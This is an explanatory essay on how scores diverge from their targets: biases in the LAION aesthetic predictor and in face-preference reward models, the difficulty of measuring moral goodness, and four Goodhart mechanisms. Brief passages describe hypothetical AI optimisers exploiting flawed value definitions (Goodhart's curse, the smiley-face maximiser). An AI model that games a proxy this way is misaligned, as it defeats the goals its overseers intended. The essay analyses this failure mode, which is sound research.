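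The audit examined the 1.2 billion web images and also ran the predictor on two art collections, 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York and 81,444 from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia. The WikiArt pictures are mostly Western works from the mid-1800s to the mid-1900s. These are some of the WikiArt results:

| Group | Images | Median score | Scored 6.5 or more |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
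| Edouard Cortès | 214 | 7.09 | 208 |
| Antoine Blanchard | 170 | 6.94 | 168 |
| Cityscapes | 4,602 | 5.97 | 539 |
| Impressionism | 13,060 | 5.89 | 646 |
| Realism | 10,733 | 5.87 | 634 |
| Pablo Picasso | 762 | 5.51 | 1 |
| Salvador Dalí | 479 | 5.17 | 0 |
| Abstract paintings | 4,968 | 4.94 | 0 |

Cortès and Blanchard were French painters of city scenes. Picasso's far greater influence doesn't prove the scores wrong, since influence isn't beauty and he was not always trying to make beautiful pictures. The result for abstract painting is harder to defend. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached 6. Anyone who accepts the scores as measurements of beauty has to believe that every one of those paintings is less beautiful than each of 208 pictures by Cortès.

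In the museum's collection, only 177 images scored 6.5 or higher, and 55 of those were by two Japanese printmakers, Katsushika Hokusai and Utagawa Hiroshige. None of the 6,191 images from the department for Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania reached 6. Taylor and colleagues regard this as a bias towards Western taste, which has long included a taste for Japanese art. They acknowledge that the cause could also be the predictor's low scores for pictures of three-dimensional objects. Only one of 37,709 images of European sculpture and decorative arts reached 6.5, so a European origin didn't do much to raise the scores of such objects. The audit can't fully separate the two causes, but keeping only pictures that score above 6.5 would exclude all of that department's African, ancient American and Oceanic images in either case.

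The web images whose captions mentioned women were more likely than average to score above 6.5 and so pass the filter, while those whose captions mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely to. This doesn't show that the predictor responds to the sex of the person in the picture, because images with different captions may also differ in lighting, pose and the kind of website they come from.

Taylor and colleagues suggest that the predictor would be better described as a measure of photorealism. That is closer than "beauty", but it doesn't fit their own figures very well. Woodblock prints are not photorealistic, and Impressionist pictures scored slightly higher than Realist ones. The museum's photographs had a median of 5.40, below the 5.73 of its European paintings. Dalí, who often painted impossible scenes with great precision, scored low. The high-scoring pictures are more alike in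 their subjects. Of the 27 pictures that Taylor and colleagues sampled from those scoring above 6.5, 11 showed landscapes or nature, nine showed cities and seven showed people.

### Attractive faces

Other scoring models learn from people's choices between images. Developers use these *preference models* as reward models and to compare image generators. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) investigated whether the people choosing were judging the image or the face in it.

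Mannering and colleagues analysed answers from 47 people recruited online. Each person ranked 20 sets of four faces, all presented as AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs. Some people were told to rank the images by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Afterwards they rated how attractive each face was. The researchers then compared only the two real photographs in each set, which should not have differed much in fidelity. Under both instructions, people tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, and the tendency was stronger when they were ranking by aesthetic preference.

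Putting portraits of attractive faces first is arguably correct when people are asked to rank by aesthetic preference, but it is a mistake when they are asked to judge fidelity, because they are judging attractiveness instead. The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain because people ranked the portraits before judging attractiveness, and may have called a face attractive partly because they had just ranked it highly.

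Mannering and colleagues also simulated a leaderboard using Elo ratings, a chess system in which the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more when the win is a surprise. When they picked the less attractive real face and the more attractive generated one from each set, the generated faces finished about 124 points ahead on average, which corresponds to winning about two comparisons in three. When they picked the more attractive real face and the less attractive generated one, the real faces led by only about 12 points. But the gap in attractiveness was much smaller in the second version, 10 points on a 100-point scale compared with 34 in the first, so the two leads aren't directly comparable. Mannering and colleagues chose the pairs to show what could happen, and they don't claim that real leaderboards are distorted by this much.

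To test the scoring models, Mannering and colleagues took 100 photographs of faces and used software to change one of 40 attributes at a time, such as hair colour, age or a general "attractive" label, which produced 16,000 edited images. "Attractive" was the attribute most strongly correlated with the score in four of the five preference models, with correlations of 0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.49 for MPS. For ImageReward the correlation was 0.30, and three other attributes were more strongly correlated with the score. Since the editing may have changed other things about the pictures, they also ran HPSv3 on unedited photographs from two collections. The correlation between attractiveness and score was 0.35 in both, so attractiveness accounted for about 12 per cent of the variation in scores.

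The LAION predictor didn't show this pattern. Its strongest correlations were with blond hair, a pointy nose and earrings, and Mannering and colleagues could find nothing that linked these features. The predictor learned from ratings of how much people liked pictures, though not from choices between two pictures, so they are only partly right to treat it as a control that didn't learn from human preferences. Training on what people like therefore doesn't always produce a strong bias towards attractive faces. The bias may depend on which pictures people see and what they are asked to do.

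This suggests that one remedy is to ask raters a better question. The instructions for ImageReward's raters stressed fidelity and how well the image matched its description, and the raters wrote comments and gave numerical ratings before ranking the images. Either practice might explain the weaker correlation, but ImageReward differs from the other models in too many ways to be sure. In the experiment with the 47 participants, asking about fidelity reduced the effect of attractiveness but did not remove it.

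The other remedy corrects the score afterwards. Mannering and colleagues replace a score S with S + β₀A + β₁, where A is the predicted attractiveness of the face. They choose β₀ and β₁ to keep the new score close to the old one while reducing the information it contains about attractiveness. If β₀ were −2, the β₀A term would lower the score by 1.8 points for a face with a predicted attractiveness of 0.9 and by 0.4 for one with 0.2. The correction reduced the correlation between HPSv3's scores and attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09 for pictures from one generator.

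The predicted attractiveness comes from another model trained on human ratings. That model agreed with people's labels 81 per cent of the time, and the correction inherits its errors. The correction also assumes that a face's attractiveness should never raise the score unless the prompt asks for it, which is reasonable for a score of image quality but much less obviously so for a score of beauty.

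### Biased raters, narrow samples and averages

Results like these have at least three possible explanations, and each calls for a different remedy. One is that raters are biased, meaning that something irrelevant to the question affects their answers. This best explains the face rankings under the fidelity instruction. Recruiting more raters wouldn't help if most of them make the same mistake, but asking a different question might.

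The raters may also have answered accurately, but other people would have answered differently. The LAION predictor learned mainly from English-speaking photographers and a small group of AI enthusiasts, which is an obvious explanation for its low scores for abstract art, though it may not be the main one. Nadal and colleagues asked 94 students with no art training to rate 120 images from 1 to 5, excluding images with clear views of people. Representational works averaged about 3.5 and abstract works about 2.8, both by well-known artists. The abstract works scored no better than postcards, snapshots and stock images of recognisable things. A predictor trained on these students' ratings would probably also have scored abstract paintings below street scenes.

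There is some evidence that taste in simple shapes varies little between countries. *Cultural Relativity in Aesthetic Judgments* (1971) compared the ratings that 179 British and 115 Japanese students gave to polygons and designs, and found high correlations between the two groups' averages. But Hübner and Ufken cite research showing that preferences for works of art are more individual than preferences for forms, so agreement about polygons doesn't show whether people elsewhere would agree with the predictor's low scores for African sculpture. Testing that would require different groups to rate the same images, which the audit did not do. The training pictures were also a narrow sample, mostly photographs from before 2012, and a wider range of raters wouldn't correct for that.

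Averaging can hide a minority's strong preference even when the raters are unbiased and perfectly representative. Suppose 30 per cent of viewers would give an abstract painting 9 and the rest would give it 4, while everyone would give a certain street scene 7. The painting averages 5.5, so a threshold of 6.5 removes it, although three viewers in ten like it more than anybody likes the street scene. The researchers who collected the photography votes kept the full spread of votes for each picture and noticed that voters disagreed most about unconventional photographs. Schuhmann trained the predictor on the averages, which discard the spread. The single ratings in the other two sets don't restore it, because a model that has to give one number to similar pictures with conflicting ratings will usually predict a score in between.

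A beauty score that averages people's ratings will favour pictures that few people dislike. Better sampling cannot fix this, because people really do disagree about which pictures are beautiful. A developer would have to publish the spread of ratings as well as the average to show that disagreement.

### What the scores do capture

A score built from ratings predicts how much one group of people would like a picture when asked in one particular way, which is still useful. Among the web images that the LAION predictor scored at 4.5 or more, the most common sources were online shops, stock-photo agencies and web hosts. Above 6.5, sites where independent artists and photographers show or sell their work became much more common. The predictor did not see the web addresses, so it was detecting something in the pictures that correlates with being made by people who care how their pictures look.

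Different scores also capture different preferences. In *Follow-Your-Preference*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) used several scoring models to train programs that fill in missing parts of images, and compared the results by eye. Training with HPSv2, the predecessor of HPSv2.1, led to bright, vivid, detailed pictures, while training with PickScore led to dimmer, simpler and more muted ones. Both models learned from people's choices between images, and developers use both as general measures of what people prefer. By Regnault's test for thermometers, they disagree too much for either to be a reliable general scale. When scores agree, as HPSv2.1 and PickScore do about attractive faces, the reason may be a shared bias.

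The owner of the photography site could reasonably use the LAION predictor to remove product shots and badly lit snapshots, and perhaps to choose among street scenes, since those pictures are all of the same kind. It would be little help in choosing between a street scene and an abstract photograph, because the subject alone would probably determine which scored higher.

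## What it would take to measure how good a person is

A rater can see all of a photograph but not all of a person's conduct, and the motives behind that conduct are even harder to observe. Psychologists nonetheless have questionnaires for honesty, compassion and many other morally relevant traits, which raises the question of whether they could also measure goodness as a whole. In *The Prospects and Challenges of Measuring a Person's Overall Moral Goodness*, Sun and Schwitzgebel (2025) use the term *moralometer* for a device that would show how good a person is overall, compared with other people.

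The paper, by a psychologist and a philosopher, doesn't rely on any one moral theory. A person's overall goodness might be the balance of their virtues and vices, the good they have done minus the harm, or how reliably they meet their obligations. On any of these accounts, an accurate moralometer would help people decide whom to hire, marry or elect. It would also let researchers find out whether good people are happier and whether studying ethics makes people better.

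A device for measuring goodness would have construct validity only if its scores reflected goodness and not something else. Sun and Schwitzgebel start from a strict definition by Borsboom and colleagues, on which a test is valid if the attribute it measures exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the scores. A mercury thermometer meets this definition because heat makes the mercury expand. A questionnaire that asks people whether they are honest fails if liars and honest people give the same answer. How valid a test needs to be depends on its use, so a measure could be good enough for comparing large groups but not for choosing between two job applicants.

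Schwitzgebel jokes in a blog post, *The Conceptual and Methodological Challenges of Developing a Moralometer* (2025), that he and Sun have already built a moralometer. He says it shone bright red, for evil, when he pointed it at an acquaintance at a conference, and that no decisive evidence has ever shown it to be less than 100 per cent accurate. The joke works because nobody has a trusted measure of goodness to check the device against.

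### Fixed and flexible criteria

A *flexible* measure lets a judge decide what goodness consists of. The judge may be the person being measured or someone who knows them, and the simplest version asks "How moral are you?" on a scale from 0 to 100. Psychologists use similar ratings. For example, *Co-occurrence Patterns of Character Strengths and Measured Core Virtues in German-Speaking Adults* uses a short description of good character and a scale from 1 (clearly not a good character) to 9 (good without exception).

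With a *fixed* measure, the researchers choose the criteria and weights in advance. They might average people's scores for compassion, honesty, fairness and loyalty, or combine how much people give to charity with how much meat they eat. Meat-eating then counts against everyone who does it, including those who see nothing wrong with it. Researchers can also mix the two approaches, for instance by giving four virtues equal weight but letting judges decide how fair or loyal somebody is.

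Suppose a psychologist gives two men a surprise bonus of $10 and counts donating it to charity as a sign of goodness. One man is unemployed and keeps the money for his child's dental treatment. The other, a well-paid official in a murderous regime, donates it. This fixed test ranks the official higher because it ignores both men's circumstances and everything else they do. If the psychologist instead asks each man's friends how moral he is, the first man's friends can allow for the dental bill. But the official's friends may work for the same regime and call him a fine man. The Nazi official Adolf Eichmann, for example, seems to have thought highly of his own character and that of other Nazis. A flexible measure can therefore reflect circumstances that a fixed one misses, but it also reflects the judges' moral mistakes.

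Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Further Methodological Troubles for the Moralometer*, adds that a fixed measure's errors are bound to be systematic, because the researchers apply the same wrong standard to everyone. Different judges make different mistakes, which may partly cancel out, but not if the judges all share the official's outlook.

### Whether there are moral facts, and who knows them

A moralometer can work only if there are general facts about how good people are. Moral sceptics deny that there are any moral facts. Relativists hold that different things are right for different people or groups, and particularists hold that what is right often depends on details of the situation that no rule could specify in advance. If the most extreme form of any of these views is true, no moralometer could work. Sun and Schwitzgebel assume that the extreme forms are false, since they would imply that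 even genocide doesn't deserve universal condemnation.

The moderate forms are harder to dismiss. Societies may reasonably differ over how much people should share with neighbours and relatives. A woman may have more excuse than a man for not helping a male stranger, because she could be taking a bigger risk. Local judges who know the situation can adjust for these differences, while a fixed measure applies the same criteria to everyone.

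Even if there are such facts, the measure has to classify characteristics correctly as good or bad. People agree about this more than one might expect. When students at two American universities rated how morally relevant various traits were, the two groups' ratings correlated at 0.98. But people who agree that compassion matters can still disagree about abortion, and whole societies can agree and be wrong, as when slavery was widely thought acceptable.

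Researchers who don't trust common opinion can use a moral theory instead, but they need the right one, and philosophers don't agree on which that is. The choice makes a big difference. On a strict utilitarian view, a person who is unpleasant to everyone nearby but saves two lives a year by giving away a tenth of their income is better than a kind person who gives nothing. A measure based on this view might be correct, but most people wouldn't recognise it as a measure of goodness, and it would be a poor guide to whom they admire, blame or trust, which is much of what psychologists want to study.

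### How much each virtue counts

The measure also has to give each part of goodness the correct weight. Imagine that Ruth scores 9 out of 10 for honesty and 4 for generosity, while Daniel scores 5 for honesty and 9 for generosity. If *w* is the share of the total that depends on honesty, then

Ruth's score = 9*w* + 4(1 − *w*)

Daniel's score = 5*w* + 9(1 − *w*)

The two scores are equal when *w* is 5/9, or about 56 per cent. With equal weights, Daniel scores higher, by 7 to 6.5. If honesty counts for 60 per cent, Ruth scores higher, by 7 to 6.6. Even with perfect information about both people, the researchers could rank either one first, depending on the weight they chose.

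The effect of equal weights depends on the scales, so choosing them is not neutral. If the researchers had scored honesty out of 20 and generosity out of 10 and added the two scores, Ruth would have beaten Daniel 22 to 19.

There may be no correct weight to find. Philosophers call two goods *incommensurable* when there is no fact about how much of one is worth how much of the other. Neth sets this problem aside when writing value as a single number, but a moralometer can't work without a solution to it. Utilitarians have a solution in principle, since they can measure every act by the pleasure and pain it causes, but nobody can trace all the consequences. Sun and Schwitzgebel recall an episode of the television comedy *The Good Place* in which a man loses four moral points for giving his grandmother a dozen roses, because exploited workers picked them, the grower used toxic pesticides and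 the profits went to a racist billionaire.

They themselves think that rough comparisons are possible and precise ones often aren't. Stalin was worse than Martin Luther King, even if Stalin had some virtues and King some vices. Likewise, somebody who scores 3 for both honesty and generosity ranks below Ruth and Daniel whatever the weights. A moralometer might therefore identify the extremes, but it would be much less able to rank the many people in the middle who, like Ruth and Daniel, are each better than the other in some way.

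### Whether a score means the same for everyone

Scores are comparable only if they mean the same thing whoever gives or receives them. In an example from Sun and Schwitzgebel, Abigail is more compassionate and fairer than Chien-Ho, but less pure and less respectful of authority. One judge, Ishtpreet, cares only about compassion and fairness and rates Abigail higher. Another, Barny, gives equal weight to all four virtues and rates Chien-Ho higher. The judges agree about what each person is like, but someone who saw only the ratings couldn't tell this, and couldn't compare Ishtpreet's 80 for one person with Barny's 75 for another.

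Judges may also use the numbers differently. According to *How to show that a cruel prank is worse* (2026), ordinary rating scales can make a cruel prank seem at least as immoral as a war crime involving murder. This absurd result disappeared when people judged the acts against an explicit moral benchmark. *Scrutinizing the Criteria for Character Strengths* recommends something similar for ratings of traits such as bravery. People probably have different ideas of bravery, so the researchers had them judge what someone did in several well-defined scenarios instead of rating bravery in the abstract. Both remedies make judges' answers easier to compare by fixing more of the criteria, which leaves judges less room to allow for circumstances.

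### A hidden cause or a sum

Psychologists often treat a trait as a hidden cause of the behaviour they measure. In this *reflective* model, an outgoing disposition makes someone talk at parties and also take the lead in meetings, so the different signs of the trait should be correlated. Questionnaire designers therefore take correlations between answers as evidence that the questions measure the same thing.

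Goodness may be more like socioeconomic status, which researchers calculate from income, education, occupation and wealth. In this *formative* model, the parts make up the total and are not effects of an underlying trait, so a pay rise improves a person's status. Sun and Schwitzgebel leave open which model fits goodness. If the formative model fits, honesty and compassion could both be part of goodness without being correlated at all.

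Correlation would then be a poor guide to what belongs in the test. Test designers commonly drop questions whose answers don't correlate with the rest, so they could drop honesty for no moral reason. An item could also correlate strongly without belonging in the test, like the flaming-skull tattoo in Scott Alexander's proposed factor of morality. Researchers could check whether the total score predicted something outside the test, such as cheating at work, but success would show only that it predicted cheating.

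The choice of model also affects how much a tester can learn from a few virtues. Suppose goodness is the sum of four virtues that count equally and vary equally between people. If every pair of virtues has a correlation of 0.5, a perfect measure of one virtue has a correlation of 0.79 with the total, compared with 0.5 if the virtues are uncorrelated. How strongly real virtues are correlated is an open question.

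### Asking people, watching them and testing their bodies

Self-report is the easiest method, and people know more about their own thoughts and conduct than anyone else does, but they also have reasons to flatter themselves. Sun and Schwitzgebel cite Anglim and colleagues, who compared people who filled in a personality questionnaire while applying for a job with people who did so for low-stakes research. On average, the applicants scored 0.50 standard deviations higher for sincerity and 0.86 higher for fairness. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average applicant scored higher for fairness than about 80 per cent of the research participants.

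If everyone exaggerated by the same amount, self-ratings would still rank people correctly. But in *Behind bars but above the bar*, Sedikides and colleagues (2014) found that prisoners rated themselves above the average member of the community on honesty, kindness and every other prosocial trait tested except obeying the law. Some of the prisoners may have been right, but it would be surprising if they were right on average. Sun and Schwitzgebel speculate that self-ratings sometimes even reverse the true order, because better people may hold themselves to higher standards and admit their faults more readily. Nobody knows how common such reversals are.

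Friends, partners and colleagues have less at stake than the person being rated, but each sees only part of that person's life and may be reluctant to report bad behaviour. People also tend to nominate informants who like them, and informants' ratings are on average even more favourable than self-ratings. The best informant would know the person well without particularly liking them, but such people are hard to find.

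Combining self-reports with informants' reports helps somewhat. Pringle, Sun and Carlson, in *What is the moral person like?*, studied 458 people and separated the views that participants and their informants shared from those that only one side held. According to PsyPost's *Moral character is shaped by self view reputation and shared perceptions*, participants whom both sides saw as more moral tended to be more generous in a Public Goods game, in which players choose how much money to put into a shared pot. So the reports contain some information about conduct, although a general tendency to rate people favourably still affected them.

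Watching what people do avoids relying on anyone's opinion, and it can give different results from asking people about their principles. Jawa Pos' *Pilih Kepentingan Banyak Orang atau Hak Individu?* describes an experiment in which 321 American adults could take a dollar from one person so that five others would each get a dollar. About 69 per cent did so, but their answers to a questionnaire about utilitarian views did not predict who would.

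It is hard to judge from an act how good a person is. Many researchers treat keeping a bonus instead of donating it as selfish. When Carlson and Crockett asked online workers why they kept the money, 47 per cent gave financial need as the main reason. Some may have been making excuses, but if even half told the truth, the usual interpretation is wrong for many people. The easiest acts to observe, such as lying about a coin flip in a laboratory, may also reveal little about conduct elsewhere. Donating a kidney reveals more, but hardly anyone does it. People hide affairs and tax evasion, and it might be unethical for a researcher to try to uncover them.

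Biological measures are much harder to fake, but they predict very little. Scores calculated from people's genes account for 2 per cent of the variation in callousness and 11 per cent in empathy. Both traits were self-reported, so even these figures only show how well the scores predict questionnaire answers. Genetic scores account for about 22 per cent of the variation in height, which is far easier to measure and more heritable. In a study of 1,105 people, differences in brain structure explained almost none of the variation in personality on average. Even a perfect genetic test would give the same result before and after a terrible person became an admirable one.

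### Why honesty and extraversion are easier

The paper began as a series of pessimistic reflections by Schwitzgebel. He invited Sun into a partly adversarial collaboration because he was impressed by how thorough she was about the risks and limitations of self-reports and informants' reports, which she was using in her own research. They came to agree that a person's overall goodness probably can't be measured accurately, but that this is no reason to give up on measuring character.

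Narrower traits such as honesty are easier to measure, partly because people who disagree about right and wrong can still agree about what is honest. Kant thought it wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding. Consequentialists think the lie is permissible or even required, but they agree that it is a lie. There is also less to weigh, because a measure of honesty only has to balance truth-telling against keeping promises and not stealing, while a measure of goodness also has to balance honesty against every other virtue.

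Extraversion is easier still. People know whether they are outgoing, their friends can see it, and few people mind admitting to being quiet. The ratings below compare the paper's claims about reports of the three traits. They reflect Sun and Schwitzgebel's judgement and are not calculated from data.

| What an accurate report needs | Overall goodness | Honesty | Extraversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People have full information about themselves | Likely | Likely | Likely |
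| People judge themselves without bias | Major difficulty | Significant difficulty | Likely |
| People are willing to report what they think of themselves | Major difficulty | Significant difficulty | Likely |
| Informants have full information | Major difficulty | Major difficulty | Likely |
| Informants judge without bias | Significant difficulty | Significant difficulty | Likely |
| Informants are willing to report what they think | Major difficulty | Significant difficulty | Likely |

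The last column may be slightly generous. Mexicans rate themselves as less sociable than Americans do, probably because people compare themselves with those around them, but audio recordings of daily life show that Mexicans are more sociable. Culture also complicates tests of honesty. Some researchers leave a wallet with someone and check whether that person emails the owner, but people in a more collectivist society may think it more honest to keep the wallet safe until the owner returns.

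A concept can be broad and controversial and still be measurable. Philosophers disagree about well-being nearly as much as they do about morality, yet questionnaires built on rival theories of well-being tend to produce similar results. One likely reason is that most people both want and enjoy good relationships and meaningful activities, so these count towards well-being on most theories. Rival accounts of goodness might converge in the same way, but so far there is less sign of it.

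A good test of honesty would still be only a subset proxy for goodness, in Neth's terms. Sun and Schwitzgebel therefore advise researchers to name their measures after what they capture, such as "moral reputation" or "charitable donations", and to be very cautious about judging individuals. They expect any practical moralometer to have at best a small to medium correlation with actual goodness. Psychologists often call a correlation of 0.3 medium. At that level, if scores and goodness both follow a bell curve, the higher scorer of two people picked at random would be the better person only about 60 per cent of the time. Comparing large groups could average out much of that noise, provided the test wasn't biased for or against one of them.

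### Whether an accurate moralometer would be welcome

Schwitzgebel's *An Accurate Moralometer Would Be So Useful... but Also Horrible?* (2022) describes an imaginary device that perfectly measures how good a person is, costs $49.95 and works like a radar gun. Schwitzgebel doesn't think he would want to live in a society full of these devices, but he has trouble saying why.

Privacy is one possible reason to object to a device that scores how good people are. Yet how a person treats others is largely other people's business, and a single number would reveal no embarrassing details. A reader replied that changes in the number might reveal them. If an employee's score fell overnight from 85 to 71.2, a boss who had learned what usually lowers a score by 13.8 points could guess that the employee had cheated on a spouse. This would be a problem only if the device responded to single acts, since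 one act might barely change a measure of settled character.

Measuring goodness might also be unfair, since people with low scores might struggle to find jobs or partners. But character, unlike height, is at least partly under a person's control, and people can properly be praised or blamed for it. The objection is stronger when the person hasn't yet done anything wrong, because excluding them would amount to punishing them in advance.

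Another reader thought people who checked the device before trusting anyone would lose something valuable, because trusting someone is itself a moral act. Schwitzgebel was ambivalent, and wondered whether trust is a virtue only because some people are untrustworthy. If so, a world that no longer needed trust might be no worse without it, just as a world without suffering would be no worse for having less compassion.

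Siscoe (2023), in *Should We Measure How Ethical We Are?*, worries that moral scores would corrupt people's motives, because those who started out wanting to do right would come to want a high score. A perfect moralometer would at least detect this, since it would score people lower if they were kind only for the sake of their scores. A realistic one probably couldn't distinguish the two motives.

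Sun and Schwitzgebel argue that a mediocre moralometer might not improve on people's own judgements of character, even though those are often bad. Its scientific backing would make people more confident in their judgements and less likely to look for further evidence. It would also repeat its mistakes. At present, a job applicant whom one employer wrongly judges dishonest can try another, who may see them differently. If every employer used the same moralometer, they would all turn the applicant away.

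## Four ways that selecting on a measure separates it from its target

An employer who hires whoever scores highest on a moralometer selects for goodness, but also for anything else that raises the score. The harm depends on what those other things are. Scott Garrabrant, an AI safety researcher, described four mechanisms, called regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial, and Manheim and Garrabrant later gave simple models of them. Selection alone can produce the regressional and extremal mechanisms. The causal mechanism also requires somebody to change things in order to raise the measure, and the adversarial one requires another party with its own aims.

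### Selecting for luck

In the *regressional* mechanism, a score equals the true value plus some error, so anyone who picks high scores selects for high errors as well as high values. Manheim and Garrabrant think no inexact measure can avoid this.

Suppose the photography site's score is a picture's beauty plus an independent error, and that both follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A score of 4 could come from a beauty of 4 and no error, from 2 and 2, or from 0 and 4. The bell curve makes a value *v* likely in proportion to e^(−v²/2), so the likelihood of a beauty of *v* together with an error of 4 − *v* is proportional to

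e^(−v²/2) × e^(−(4−v)²/2) = e^(−(v−2)² − 4)

This is another bell curve, with its peak at 2, so a picture that scores 4 has an expected beauty of 2. In general, when beauty and error both average 0, the expected beauty is the score multiplied by the variance of beauty and divided by the sum of the two variances. If the error had three times the variance of beauty, a picture that scores 4 would have an expected beauty of 1.

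In this case, the chosen picture is on average less beautiful than its score suggests, but selection still helps. With equal variances, the top-scoring picture of 100 has an average score of 3.55 and an average beauty of 1.77, whereas a picture chosen at random has an average beauty of 0. For the top-scoring picture of 10,000, the averages are 5.45 and 2.72. Without further information, the owner can do no better than choose the picture with the highest score.

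The sign of this mechanism is that the winners do worse on a held-out measure, one that nobody used to choose them, but remain well above average. If a charity picks its volunteer of the year from one colleague's ratings, a second colleague will probably rate the winner lower, even if the winner hasn't changed.

### The optimiser's curse

Decision analysts call this disappointment the *optimiser's curse*. It generalises the *winner's curse* from auctions, which Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* illustrates with an item worth $10 to every bidder. If each person bids $10 plus or minus a random error, the bids are right on average, but the winning bid is probably too high. Likewise, anyone who estimates the value of several options and takes the one that looks best has probably overestimated its value.

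The curse is worse when some options are harder to estimate than others. Arbital gives an example with five actions worth $10 each, whose estimates have a standard deviation of $2, and five worth −$20 each, whose estimates have a standard deviation of $100. The action with the highest estimate is a bad one about nine times in ten. Choosing it loses about $17 on average, while choosing at random loses only $5. So even when errors are unbiased and normally distributed, picking the highest estimate can be worse than choosing at random if the errors are larger for the worse options. A beauty score would have this problem if its errors were much larger for botched photographs than for good ones.

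The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the combination of this effect and Goodhart's law *Goodhart's curse*. Someone who gives a powerful optimiser a slightly wrong definition of value should expect it to find the places where the definition overstates value. High scores are most common in those places, so the optimiser needs no ill will to find them, and a wider search finds more.

### When the tails come apart

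Imperfect correlation also explains why the most extreme case on one measure is rarely the most extreme on another. Scott Alexander's *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, on Slate Star Codex, takes this idea from a LessWrong post by the commenter Thrasymachus. Arm strength and grip strength are closely correlated, but the person with the strongest arm usually doesn't have the strongest grip. If the correlation were 0.9, the person with the strongest arm among ten thousand would be about 3.85 standard deviations above average in arm strength and about 3.47 above average in grip strength. Two or three of the others would typically have a stronger grip.

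Alexander thinks words such as "strength" and "happiness" refer to bundles of correlated things. Scandinavian countries come first when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when people report positive emotions, and African countries when they rate how meaningful their lives are. Everybody can agree that a rich man with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in constant pain without deciding which part of happiness matters more, but they have to decide that to settle whether Finland or Costa Rica is happier.

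Alexander applies this to morality. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who think morality consists of rules all agree that stealing from the poor is bad and giving to charity is good. But a utilitarian who followed utilitarianism to its limit might fill the universe with rats on heroin, while a believer might have everyone spend their lives singing praises inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. A measure of goodness based on any of these theories could give the same results as measures based on the others for everyone a psychologist is likely to meet, but a powerful enough agent that optimised for it could still do something monstrous.

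Alexander rightly doubts that the metaphor fits this last case. People with the strongest arms still have very good grips, whereas the believer would find the utilitarian's ideal universe abominable. Alexander instead compares the theories to train lines in the San Francisco area that share a track as far as West Oakland and then go to opposite ends of the map. Imperfect correlation explains why two good measures have different winners, but for one measure's winner to be terrible by the other, the relationship between the measures must itself change.

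### Leaving the ordinary range

In the *extremal* mechanism, a score tracks the value over the range where people observed it, but selecting for high scores leads to cases outside that range, where it doesn't. One cause is an oversimplified rule. Suppose a picture's beauty is 10*s* − *s*², where *s* is its colour saturation, and every picture on the site has a saturation between 0 and 3. Over that range beauty rises from 0 to 21, and a program that gives 7 points per unit of saturation is off by at most 2.25 points. At a saturation of 5, beauty peaks at 25 but the program gives 35, and at 10, beauty is back to 0 but the program gives 70.

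The relationship between a measure and its target can also change past a certain point. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is an instrument that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Larger donations may indicate a better person within the range most people give, but not when someone gives away the money for their children's food.

The extremal mechanism can be recognised when a score agrees well with a held-out measure in ordinary cases but badly near the top. The highest scorers also tend to look unlike anything the designers used to build the measure. Arbital's example is an AI system that maximises smiles as a proxy for happiness and ends up making microscopic smiley faces. Making people happy would also make them smile more, so the proxy would have looked sound to anyone who checked it on people.

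### Raising the sign without the value

The *causal* mechanism occurs when somebody raises the measure in a way that doesn't raise the value. Perhaps careful photographers take more beautiful pictures and also write longer captions, so long captions predict beauty. If the owner made everybody write at least 200 words, captions would get longer but the pictures wouldn't improve, and caption length would no longer distinguish careful photographers from careless ones. Similarly, volunteering would no longer be a sign of generosity if an employer made it compulsory.

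In these examples a third thing causes both the sign and the value. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe interventions on a step between the value and the measure, and interventions on the measure alone, as when a teacher changes the pupils' grades. None of these cases requires an extreme score, which helps to distinguish them from the extremal mechanism. In such cases the correlation persists wherever people leave things alone, but an intervention doesn't change the value at all. The owner could check for this by asking a random half of the photographers for long captions and seeing whether their pictures improved.

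### Other people's aims

In the *adversarial* mechanism, someone whose aims differ from those of the person who set the measure takes advantage of it. Sometimes the person who set the measure gave them the motive. Manheim and Garrabrant recall a story, possibly untrue, that British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. The job applicants, who described themselves as fairer than research participants did, also had a motive to raise their scores.

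The other party may not need any reward. Suppose a camera company wants pictures taken with its cameras on the site's front page, and learns that the program gives vivid pictures higher scores. It uploads only its most vivid pictures, and the owner's selection process puts them on the front page. Every picture is genuine, but among those that pass the threshold, vividness now has more to do with the brand of camera than with beauty.

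A gap between the measure and its target that opens only after people learn the rule suggests this mechanism, especially if the gap is widest among those who gain from a high score. Scores may also bunch just above a threshold. These signs can be hard to separate from those of the other mechanisms, because adversaries often exploit those mechanisms. For example, photographers who push saturation far beyond the usual range are exploiting an extremal error, and those who buy followers are exploiting a causal one.

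### One flawed picture in a hundred

A rare flaw is enough to make harder selection give worse results. Suppose the quality of the site's pictures follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each picture's score equals its quality, except that one picture in 100, regardless of quality, has a flaw that adds 10 to its score. The owner draws some pictures at random and shows visitors the top scorer, which AI researchers call *best-of-n* selection.

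| Pictures drawn | Chance that at least one is flawed | Expected quality of the top scorer |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 10% | 1.39 |
| 20 | 18% | 1.54 |
| 100 | 63% | 1.09 |
| 300 | 95% | 0.86 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 1.50 |

A batch of 10 or 20 pictures usually contains no flawed picture, so the best one wins. If a batch contains one flawed picture, that picture wins whatever its quality, which averages 0. The winner's expected quality peaks at a batch size of about 25 and falls to its lowest point, about 0.82, at around 225. The owner would see nothing wrong in the scores, because the average top score rises from 2.4 for batches of 10 to 10.4 for batches of 300.

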